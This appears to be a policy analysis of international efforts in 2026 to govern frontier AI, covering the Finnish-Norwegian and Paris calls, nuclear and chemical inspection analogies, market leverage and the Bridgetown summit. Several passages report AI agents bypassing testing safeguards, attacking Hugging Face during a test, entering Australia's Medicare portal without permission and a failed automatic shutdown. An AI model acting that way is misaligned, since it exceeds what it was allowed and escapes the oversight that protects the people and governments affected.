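Europe also relies on market access to inspect developers abroad. Its officials have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, but they can demand access to a model and fine the company or restrict its sales if it refuses. This works on OpenAI, which has a lot to lose in Europe, but it would hardly work on a developer with no European customers or assets. Europeans could still download that developer's open-weight models.

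The AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers trained them, so a company cannot avoid it by moving a data centre. But a law that restricts training itself is easier to escape. Congress could apply Amodei's proposed waiting period to American companies even when they train abroad, but it has no authority over a Chinese company training in China.

Laws can also change. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Donald Trump accuses the EU of targeting American technology companies, and in December 2025 he ordered his Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Any government that regulates alone can come under this kind of pressure. A treaty gives only partial protection because states can leave it, as the United States has twice left the Paris climate agreement.

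AlgorithmWatch is therefore right that governments do not have to wait for a treaty. The United States could require monitoring, outside audits and supervised testing at nearly all the leading American laboratories, but it has chosen not to. Europe could impose much of the same on companies that sell there. The claim that companies cannot close the gap alone holds up well, but the claim that states cannot do so alone is too broad, because Washington has the power to act and lacks the political will.

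But no single state can make its own companies slow down for long without worrying about foreign competitors, and most states cannot make a frontier developer do anything. Existing reporting duties don't help those states either. Companies report to California under its law and to Brussels under Europe's, but neither law obliges them to warn Australia that an agent has entered its Medicare portal. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for enforcing the AI Act, says the Commission is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN because such incidents often cross borders.

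## Two calls by heads of government

Countries without a frontier developer can do little about unsafe models by themselves, so in the autumn of 2026 some of them tried acting together. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met. President Emmanuel Macron of France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten AI companies also signed. Neither document is binding or has the support of the United States or China.

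### What Finland and Norway want

According to Anews, Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that the initiative was a response to concerns from people at AI companies. The document makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before release, and independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
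3. UN member states should build on existing international bodies and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that Britain, France and the two leading AI powers were not among the signatories. Leaders of other countries can still sign.

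The leaders justify their call partly by pointing out that AI systems have bypassed testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. Tests before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. Independent evaluators might have helped if they had been able to examine how OpenAI ran its tests.

It is also unclear what "mandatory" means in a request to companies. A company can promise to test every model and later drop the promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Only governments can make the tests mandatory, and the government with the most power over these companies has not signed.

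How much access is "sufficient" is also open to dispute. An evaluator who can only talk to a finished model can test whether it will help someone make a nerve agent, but she would need the training records to find out whether training rewarded it for cheating. Companies regard those records as some of their most valuable secrets.

The request for shared incident reports is more practical. Anthony Albanese signed the call the same month he disclosed the Medicare intrusion. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed, so the Commission could share with Australia the incident reports it receives under the AI Act. Companies would presumably want some details kept confidential, and the Commission would hear less about incidents that don't affect Europe.

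The leaders were most cautious about the new institution, asking UN members only to "explore" it. António Guterres welcomed the idea the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar request in June, telling the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, that the world needed a forum to set globally accepted standards for testing, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

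cash.ch describes the institution as one that would set binding standards, but the text does not say they would be binding. "Enable verification" is vague as well. It could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or just publishing a method that governments may use themselves. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about years of negotiation applies most strongly to this part of the call.

### How nuclear inspections work

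Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept checks on all their nuclear material. The process has four stages:

1. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it.
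2. Each site keeps accounts of what comes in and what goes out.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits.
4. If the agency's board of 35 countries finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the Security Council.

The accounting works like a bank balance:

*missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

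A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg should end it with 520 kg. If inspectors find only 512 kg, 8 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough plutonium for one bomb, so its inspectors would want an explanation quickly.

The method is less precise at a large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without any theft. The cameras and seals help make up for this.

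Accounting also covers only material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. The agency responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of hidden work, but only in states that accept it.

International rules can take years to enforce. In August 2002 an exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. If a rule about AI models took more than four years to enforce, the models involved would probably no longer be in use.

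### Would this work for AI?

Some features of frontier AI suit this kind of inspection much better than others:

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is hard to obtain | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Large numbers of advanced chips |
| Whether people can copy it | No | They can copy finished models but not chips |
| Signs of hidden work | Radiation and tiny traces of material | Heavy electricity use during training, but almost nothing from a stored model |
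| Amount that signals danger | About 8 kg of plutonium | States have not agreed on one |
| Who has it | Mostly governments and regulated utilities | Mostly private companies |

The IAEA's accounting method would not work for finished models. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals a copy leaves the original in place, so the accounts would show nothing missing.

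Chips are more like uranium because they are expensive, a developer needs a lot of them, and a large cluster needs a big building with a lot of power. Inspectors could therefore count them, although a count doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. An agency modeled on the IAEA would have to concentrate on training, because it could not keep track of copies of a model after it was trained.

A more serious problem for Støre's comparison is that the treaty's compulsory checks apply only to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, where almost all the frontier models are. An AI agency has to include the leading powers to be of much use, but the IAEA system developed partly because it required so little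 of the nuclear powers.

Even if they joined, an agency that referred cases to the Security Council could do little about either, because both have a veto.

The nuclear bargain may be a more useful precedent than the inspections. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with nuclear power and medicine in return. The Finnish and Norwegian call also says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Kenya or South Africa might more readily accept strict rules on powerful models in exchange for computing power and access to those models.

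### Chemical plants, airlines and epidemics

Chemical weapons inspection is more like auditing an AI company, because some of the chemicals inspectors check have ordinary industrial uses and private companies make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans these weapons for all its members, including the United States and China, unlike the nuclear treaty, which has two classes of state.

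Its inspectors visit private plants under rules that protect trade secrets. For example, a plant may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. AI companies could hardly object to such rules in principle, since they already cite trade secrets as their reason for limiting what evaluators see.

The convention also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. A demand is a public accusation, and the accused country can make one in return. Routine visits would suit AI better because they don't require an accusation.

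Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization agree on safety standards, and each puts them into its own law, much as Altman suggested at the Security Council for AI standards. The organisation audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and does not inspect the airlines itself. It cannot punish a state that supervises them badly, but other countries can refuse to let that state's aircraft in.

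This arrangement avoids the Security Council's veto. If the United States supervised its laboratories poorly, other countries could restrict those laboratories' models. These restrictions would be harder to enforce than a ban on an aircraft, which has to land in the country that wants to keep it out. People can get round restrictions on an online service, and they can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

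The nearest precedent for convening states quickly is in public health, where gathering experts has proved much easier than getting governments to act on their advice. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could become an international emergency. Experts then advise the organisation's director-general on whether to declare one. In January 2020 the experts met about Covid-19, failed to agree, and met again a week later, after which the director-general declared an emergency. Many governments still did little until March.

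### What capability thresholds could do

Convening states when models cross a capability threshold would be one answer to the evidence dilemma. Governments would decide in advance how much evidence justifies an emergency meeting, so they wouldn't have to argue about it after a worrying model appeared. They would give up very little by agreeing to meet, and even a government that opposes limits on AI might want to know if a foreign company had built a dangerous model.

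Measuring capability would be harder. Suppose states had agreed in May 2026 to meet once a model's time horizon reached 160 hours, or about a month of skilled work. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so reaching the threshold would take at most a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. Models would reach it by about June 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, or by about April 2028 if it doubled every seven.

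But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could be sure when this agreement required states to meet. One country could say that a model had passed the threshold while the developer's government denied it, and both could cite a respectable test.

A threshold also gives developers a reason to test their models less thoroughly. If crossing it could lead to restrictions, a company benefits when its own tests are weak or its model does badly on them. The company has less reason to avoid a result above the threshold if the only consequence is a meeting, but the meeting may achieve little. Independent evaluators would reduce this problem, provided the company does not control which tests they run.

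States could also agree to meet after certain events, such as a confirmed case of AI agents entering another country's government systems. Such events are easier to confirm than a capability, but some harm may already have occurred by then. The Medicare intrusion would have met this condition in June, though Australia didn't know about it until September.

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks and to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit produced no common thresholds. The Finnish and Norwegian call takes up the idea but does not propose a number, a test or a body to run it.

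### The Paris Call

Macron launched the Paris Call on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in the discussions, many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not.

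Of the six countries, only France had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch, so the Paris Call added more companies than governments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency describes the declaration as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies to promote a coordinated international response. This seems overstated, because 16 companies, including Google and Meta, had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit, and the Paris Call cites them.

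Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but did not sign. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part. The French presidency reported that the participants agreed on the need for an international governance framework for AI's security risks. The reported agreement is weak evidence that American policy has changed, since the United States did not sign.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accept part of the second claim in the UN debate. But the word "all" leaves room for national laws to manage many of the risks, so a government could agree with this sentence without wanting a treaty.

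The signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Evaluation:** They will set up a common framework for testing models and managing their risks. The tests will cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. The signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public database.
- **Warnings:** They will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
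- **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and have ways to shut them down. Policymakers will clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The promise on shutdowns is important because OpenAI's automatic shutdown had failed during training seven weeks earlier. An evaluator could check this promise fairly easily by asking the company to stop a group of running agents and timing how long it takes. Agents that have copied data or left programs on computers the company does not control would be a harder problem.

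The whistleblower channels could help catch problems that pre-release tests miss, because employees know about internal models long before outsiders do. Much of what the public knows about doubts inside the companies comes from unnamed staff talking to journalists. But a French or Canadian channel would be less useful to an engineer in San Francisco unless American law also protected her from retaliation by her employer.

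The public database would make it easier to compare models if companies ran the same tests under the same conditions. Otherwise, a good score may only reflect an easy test. A company could also withhold its worst results as too sensitive to publish, sometimes with good reason, since detailed results on biological weapons could help someone make one.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, says the Paris Call is weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, Stanciuc reports. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency gave no timetable and described no sanctions. The text has only the legal force of a "diplomatic statement", which is how the Dutch government published it (Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)).

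CeSIA is right that nothing happens to a company that breaks its promises, but the Paris Call may still have some effect if evaluators and journalists use it to ask each company for evidence. A customer or investor who relied on a promise the company ignored might also have a legal complaint, although its success would depend on national law.

### Using market access as leverage

LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers, which have some influence but much less than the United States or China, combine their markets. Companies would have to meet common safety conditions or lose access to all of these countries at once.

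How strong this threat is depends on how much a company earns in those countries, which can be roughly judged from the size of their economies. The six governments behind the Paris Call account for about 7% of world output. The governments that first signed the Finnish and Norwegian call account for about 25%, close to the American share, if the Commission's signature counts for the whole EU. Adding Britain and Japan would bring this to about 32%.

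Suppose that an AI company makes a profit of €20 billion a year, spread across countries in proportion to their output:

- Losing the six Paris Call countries would cost it about €1.4 billion a year.
- Losing all the countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call, including the whole EU, would cost it about €5 billion.
- Losing Britain and Japan as well would bring the cost to about €6.4 billion.

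As with Europe's rules alone, this is enough leverage to impose tests and audits but not a long delay. If a delay cost the company €10 billion, the countries imposing it would need to account for more than half the company's profits, which would be very difficult without American customers. Americans probably account for a larger share of AI spending than of world output, which would make the coalition weaker than these figures suggest.

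But competition between companies could make it stronger. If OpenAI left and Anthropic stayed, Anthropic could take OpenAI's customers in a quarter of the world economy. OpenAI would lose money and help its rival pay for the next model. Each company would therefore have a reason to accept the conditions if it expected the others to. The pressure would disappear if all the companies left together, although that could get them into trouble with competition authorities.

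A company could still withhold its models, as Meta once did in the EU. The American government can also order it to. In June the Trump administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. The company said it did not think the security concern justified this.

Macron reacted by asking the United States to share its models. He called the American order "strictly nationalist" and warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Asking for access weakens any threat to shut out American models, because a company may doubt that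 European governments would ban products they have just requested, especially if their banks need them to find security flaws.

Each member of the coalition would also be tempted to make an exception. If Canada refused a new model while Australia allowed it, Australian companies could gain an advantage over Canadian ones. Customers might switch to a Chinese open-weight model that meets none of the conditions, and then the coalition would have given up useful products without becoming much safer. Its conditions would have to apply to every model above a certain level of ability, wherever it came from.

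European governments are trying to make it harder for other countries to cut off their access to advanced technologies. On 3 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight large European companies had pledged to work together on AI projects. Mistral and ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, plan to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, so Europe should invest where the risks of dependency are greatest (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)).

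The Netherlands, which signed both calls, also has leverage that most other signatories lack, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Limiting sales of these machines could slow AI development anywhere, but it would hurt ASML and anger the US government, so it is hard to imagine a Dutch government doing this to enforce a safety test.

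Building more European models could work against the aim of slowing development. A stronger Mistral would make Europe less vulnerable to an American ban, but it would also be another competitor with a reason to develop models quickly. European regulators would at least have direct authority over it.

### From Paris to the G20 and Geneva

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he has since proposed his Manchester Compact. The G20 has 21 members, counting the EU and the African Union. Six member countries and the European Commission had signed at least one of the two calls when they were launched. Britain, as host, brings the number of supporters of common safety rules to eight, but Burnham also has to persuade the United States and China.

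Japan may be easier to persuade. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more international exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways, Libnanews reports. A common testing method that each country applies through its own law would fit her position. It would also be close to what Michael Kratsios says the United States will accept, as long as he sees it as sharing best practices.

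Geneva is due to host the next global AI summit in June 2027, before the G20 leaders meet under Britain's presidency. These summits have mostly produced voluntary declarations, which countries can refuse to sign. The United States and Britain refused to sign the main declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, while about 60 other countries signed it. A group of willing states could therefore adopt common thresholds in Geneva without waiting for the United States, but those thresholds would apply to few frontier developers unless the states made them a condition of selling in their markets.

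Geneva is also the first good opportunity to check the promises companies made in the Paris Call seven months earlier. By then the signatories should be able to name the tests in their common framework and put some results in the public database. If OpenAI and Anthropic have published comparable results by June, governments that did not join will have less reason to call the project unworkable.

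## The Bridgetown proposal for a risk management framework

On 23 November 2026, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, and António Guterres hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, where Guterres asked states for a common framework for managing AI's risks. Barbados has about 280,000 people, and few AI companies would notice losing it as a market, so it lacks the leverage that European governments hope to use. The Bridgetown proposal is at least as much about the countries that use frontier models as about the few companies that build them, which are mainly what the Finnish, Norwegian and French calls address.

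Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave the reasons in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He said the countries most exposed to AI should help shape decisions about it. He also said risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier.

### Who came, and why nobody negotiated

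The organisers expected about 150 people, some of them online, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN Panel. Berliner Zeitung, citing advance information from the UN, gives the number as more than 250.

The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts. Experts can explain how Chinese laboratories test their models, but they usually cannot commit the government to anything. Berliner Zeitung reports that there is no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Bridgetown was a preliminary meeting by the standard Guterres set in September, when he said it was "absolutely essential to have everybody on board" at a serious international summit on AI, according to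 AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

The organisers did not plan to negotiate a text. Negotiations could have taken months, and a government that disliked the idea could have used that time to weaken the wording. Without negotiations, the hosts could say what they wanted, but their closing call is not binding. Berliner Zeitung describes the call as a political appeal with no firm promises of money, and says it is unclear which states will formally support it.

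Guterres also made two different requests that day. In his speech, he urged states to develop a framework "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference, he asked them to "begin discussions" on one, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. The first request requires an agreed text by November 2027, whereas states could satisfy the second by holding a meeting.

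A year is a short time for the UN. The summit did not cover military uses of AI, although Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Shortly before the summit, governments had extended their Geneva talks on these weapons until 2028.

### What the framework would contain

Guterres has only outlined the framework. masquenoticiasblog's *Advierten que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* (2026) lists shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for each country to put these into practice. In his opening speech, which WAM (2026) paraphrases, he also asked for common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents.

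Assessments of the same model are hard to compare when institutes use different methods. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on one attempt in ten. An institute that allows a single attempt will report a success rate of 10%. Another institute that allows ten attempts, and counts the model as successful if any of them works, will report about 65%. Both results are correct, but a minister who reads them side by side could think they came from different models. A common method would specify the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and whether its safeguards were on.

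Shared terms matter for similar reasons. If one country counts every failed attempt to leave a sandbox as an incident and another counts only successful break-ins, the first country's AI will appear much more dangerous.

Testing in local languages could find faults that developers miss. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN Panel, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. If a model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests in English but only 90 in a Creole, it would give ten times as many dangerous answers in the Creole, and an English test would not reveal the difference. Testing in local languages needs fluent speakers, so Barbados may be better equipped for it than a laboratory in San Francisco.

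Gill wants states to share near misses as well as serious incidents. Reporting a near miss can alert others to a fault before it harms anyone. But a company finds it easier to keep quiet about a near miss, because there is no victim to complain.

Independent oversight is the vaguest part of the proposal. In his speech Guterres wanted it to support the framework, and at the press conference he wanted it for advanced models. Overseeing the framework would mean checking whether states had done what they agreed to do, while overseeing models would require access to laboratories. He has not said which body would do either job. The UN Panel could do neither under its present mandate, which is to synthesise existing research.

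Most of these ideas are older than the summit. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a common system for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. In July Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", according to a UN transcript. It wanted states to agree on terminology, comparable risk classifications, incident reporting and multilingual tests before their next meeting in 2027, and to work towards recognising one another's audits.

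### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Costa Rica made its proposal at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador called the Dialogue the first UN platform for discussing the subject, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, because every UN member could take part in the negotiations that created the Dialogue. The figure is more plausibly the number of countries that were absent from earlier AI summits and from groups such as the G7. The Geneva meeting gave them a first chance to question the terms on which they receive the technology. Guterres told the meeting that someone was running an experiment on their societies "without a plan and without consent".

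The United States had already rejected the Dialogue. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel in February, the American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN record. A framework that comes out of the Dialogue will probably face the same objection, even if its contents are modest.

### Compatible rules instead of one rule

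Gill says the framework would give each country a structure for building its own safety arrangements. He insists that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, so it would not create legal duties for states or companies. The United States already has something similar, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that its National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Guterres's proposal has almost the same name, but he also wants independent oversight.

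Suppose a model completes 60% of a standard set of hacking tasks. A single global rule might require every country to ban any model that scores above 50%. With compatible national systems, every country would accept the test result but make its own decision. One might ban the model, another restrict it to vetted security firms, and a third allow it.

Compatibility also saves work. If 20 countries each had their own risk scale, comparing every pair would take 190 conversions, but converting each scale to a common reference would take only 20. A developer could then submit one set of results instead of 20.

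At the Geneva meeting, a panellist who works with AI companies argued for a similar division. She said that tests should be the same everywhere, but that rules for using AI should suit each country and industry. She worried that rules would be out of date by the time governments finished them, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Tests can become outdated too, and they are easier to replace if they aren't written into a treaty.

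In the hacking example, however, the third country knows how dangerous the model is and allows it anyway. If its companies then gain customers, the other two may relax their rules. The common test would let everyone see this happening, but it would not give anyone the power to stop it.

### States that buy what they cannot test

The main argument for the framework is that countries bear risks from AI that they cannot assess. A country without a frontier developer may still depend on frontier models in its banks, hospitals and ministries. The developer knows much more about these models' faults than the buyer does. The buyer may have nobody who could find them, and so has to trust the developer or do without the models.

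Gill supports this with figures from the *World Development Report 2026*. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, Head Topics reports. With roughly 85 high-income economies and 25 low-income ones, that is about six teams per rich country and one for every four poor countries. The comparison leaves out middle-income countries, where most people live. Also, a team that can clean up after an ordinary cyberattack may not know how to test an AI agent.

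A country's size matters as well as its income. The World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income economy, but a country of its size would struggle to staff an AI safety institute.

Small countries could rely on larger ones for some tests, as they often do for aircraft and medicines. Barbados has little reason to repeat a British test of whether a model can explain nerve agents, but it has reason to check whether the model refuses to explain them when asked in the local dialect, or gives safe medical advice to Barbadian patients. A sensible framework would therefore let countries share the expensive tests and would fund local ones.

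Expertise does not guarantee access either. The European Commission has far more specialists than Barbados, but in May it still could not get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A well-trained institute in a small country could test any model sold to the public, but it would probably have to ask another government or the developer about models used only inside a laboratory.

### Mottley's two demands

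Asked about an AI agent that hacks a bank in Barbados, Mottley said the laboratory behind it should be liable. She also wants her government to be able to switch off the AI it has bought, and to make this a condition of the purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung.

The off-switch would help when a product that Barbados uses starts to misbehave, though it would have to be paired with a backup, because turning off a hospital's AI may cause its own emergency. It would not stop the agent that attacks the bank in the example, which could be running in a foreign data centre. OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal even though Australia had not bought them for that purpose.

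Other people currently control the switch. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June, the company had to cut off everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. The article adds that disconnecting a user from a data centre is simple, while shutting down software on a user's own device is harder. Mottley's demand is therefore technically modest for cloud services.

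Bargaining power is a bigger obstacle. Barbados accounts for less than 0.01% of world output, so a company with a profit of €20 billion a year would earn less than €2 million of it there if its profit were spread in proportion to output. The company could easily refuse an unusual contract, but refusing would be harder if dozens of countries used a standard clause in the framework.

Liability works better in the bank's case, but the bank would need evidence that a particular company's agent was responsible. If it won in Barbados and the laboratory had no assets there, it would usually have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

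The industry has moved slightly towards Mottley. On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at a reception attended by executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms," the principles state, as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under this principle, a government that deploys a faulty system could be responsible for part of the damage. The principles are not intended to shape future regulation, so the bank could not rely on them in court.

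### What three billion dollars would buy

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help countries test and use AI. In July he said he would ask the General Assembly to create it "to build skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere", Ajker Patrika reports. The Bridgetown call sets a target of about $3 billion in initial commitments but names no donors.

A $3 billion fund shared equally among 130 developing countries would give each about $23 million, or $4.6 million a year over five years. That could pay for a small team of evaluators and some rented computing power, but it would not enable these countries to compete at the frontier of AI development. If an advanced chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the entire fund would buy 75,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

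Pooling resources would let countries do more with the same money. Participants at the summit discussed sharing computing capacity within regions, and the UN already has a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions. A regional centre could run the tests that every country needs, while national teams handled languages and local uses.

UN projects to build AI capacity also seem to need better coordination. A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 such projects, but only 87, or 14%, involved more than one body. The projects focused much more on tools and research than on training. Another $3 billion could produce more reports and software for ministries that still lack the staff to use them.

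### The case for access first

Many developing countries worry more about going without AI than about losing control of it. In August 2025 Iraq's delegate, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, welcomed the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue but warned other states not to mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its priorities. According to the UN record, those priorities included "robust capacity-building".

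Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, conceded in his video message to the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but said that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI, so it would benefit from faster adoption. The two statements can still be consistent, because a clinic that uses an established model to translate leaflets adds little to the danger from an experimental agent in California.

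They conflict more over open-weight models. These are often the cheapest way for a poor country to get powerful AI that no foreign government can switch off, but their makers can do the least to prevent misuse. Discouraging the use of these models would hurt Kenya more than Germany, but a framework that ignored them would leave out much of the AI that poorer countries use.

The day after the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the Russian-drafted resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to the Russian site 72news. The resolution's title expresses support for the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. Besides warning about monopoly, the text calls for developing countries to have wider access and excludes military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*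 (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Life.ru adds that it covers the digital divide and linguistic diversity, both also on the agenda in Bridgetown.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, says that Western states objected most to the passages on sharing technology and development aid, and used pretexts to delay decisions, though he is describing his opponents' motives. The European Union had welcomed the Panel in 2025 and in February, so it probably didn't vote against the text because of the Panel. It may have feared a commitment to hand over technology, or objected to Russia reopening a subject that the Assembly had settled without a vote. Vedomosti reports that 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution in July 2024 that also called for helping developing countries with AI, so the aim of wider access alone probably doesn't explain the opposition.

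Chumakov also claimed that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments. The text was approved, but the 79 votes in favour were only 44% of the 178 cast, counting abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Guterres needs support from both the developing countries that voted for the text and the Western countries that could pay for his fund.

### Without Washington and Beijing

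States could carry out several parts of the framework without the two leading powers. They could agree on terms, test models already on the market, publish results in local languages and tell one another when AI agents attack their systems. They could also examine Chinese open-weight models in detail, because anyone can download them.

Sharing reports can be useful even among countries that each detect few incidents. Suppose each country has a 5% chance of noticing a fault in a model. If 30 countries look independently and share their findings, the chance that at least one notices it is about 79%. If each has only a 0.5% chance, that falls to about 14%. An exchange between countries that cannot detect incidents would contain few reports, so the fund may have to come before the exchange.

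Other parts need the developers' cooperation. Outsiders cannot oversee an unreleased model, or learn about an accident inside a laboratory, unless the company lets them or a government forces it to. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common tests and incident reporting, so they might join a framework even if the American government ignores it. But they could leave as soon as it became inconvenient, and the American government could order them to restrict foreign access again.

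A standard can have force without being a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short of them. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. Barbados was on one of the task force's lists from 2020 to 2024. But the United States and the other large financial centres support that system, and small states have found it hard to resist. The Bridgetown framework would instead need small buyers to put pressure on the most powerful countries and companies.

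Market access could give developers a commercial reason to take part in the framework. Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that agreement to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for selling in a market, and said that 18 heads of state and government now supported them. The Finnish and Norwegian call has grown to 32 states and the European Commission. Those governments could require results from the framework's tests before a model goes on sale.

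Even then, the framework would mainly help countries check the AI systems they buy. It would do much less about the models being developed in laboratories, which may be improving faster than anyone can control them. Nothing in Guterres's outline would slow the training of a model or require a company to stop it.

### After Guterres

Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He said he would advise his successor, who had not yet been chosen, to treat AI as a priority, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

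The General Assembly created both the Panel and the Dialogue, so neither depends on the Secretary-General. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, and the Dialogue meets again in May. The framework rests only on an appeal by two hosts, so the next Secretary-General could drop it without a vote.

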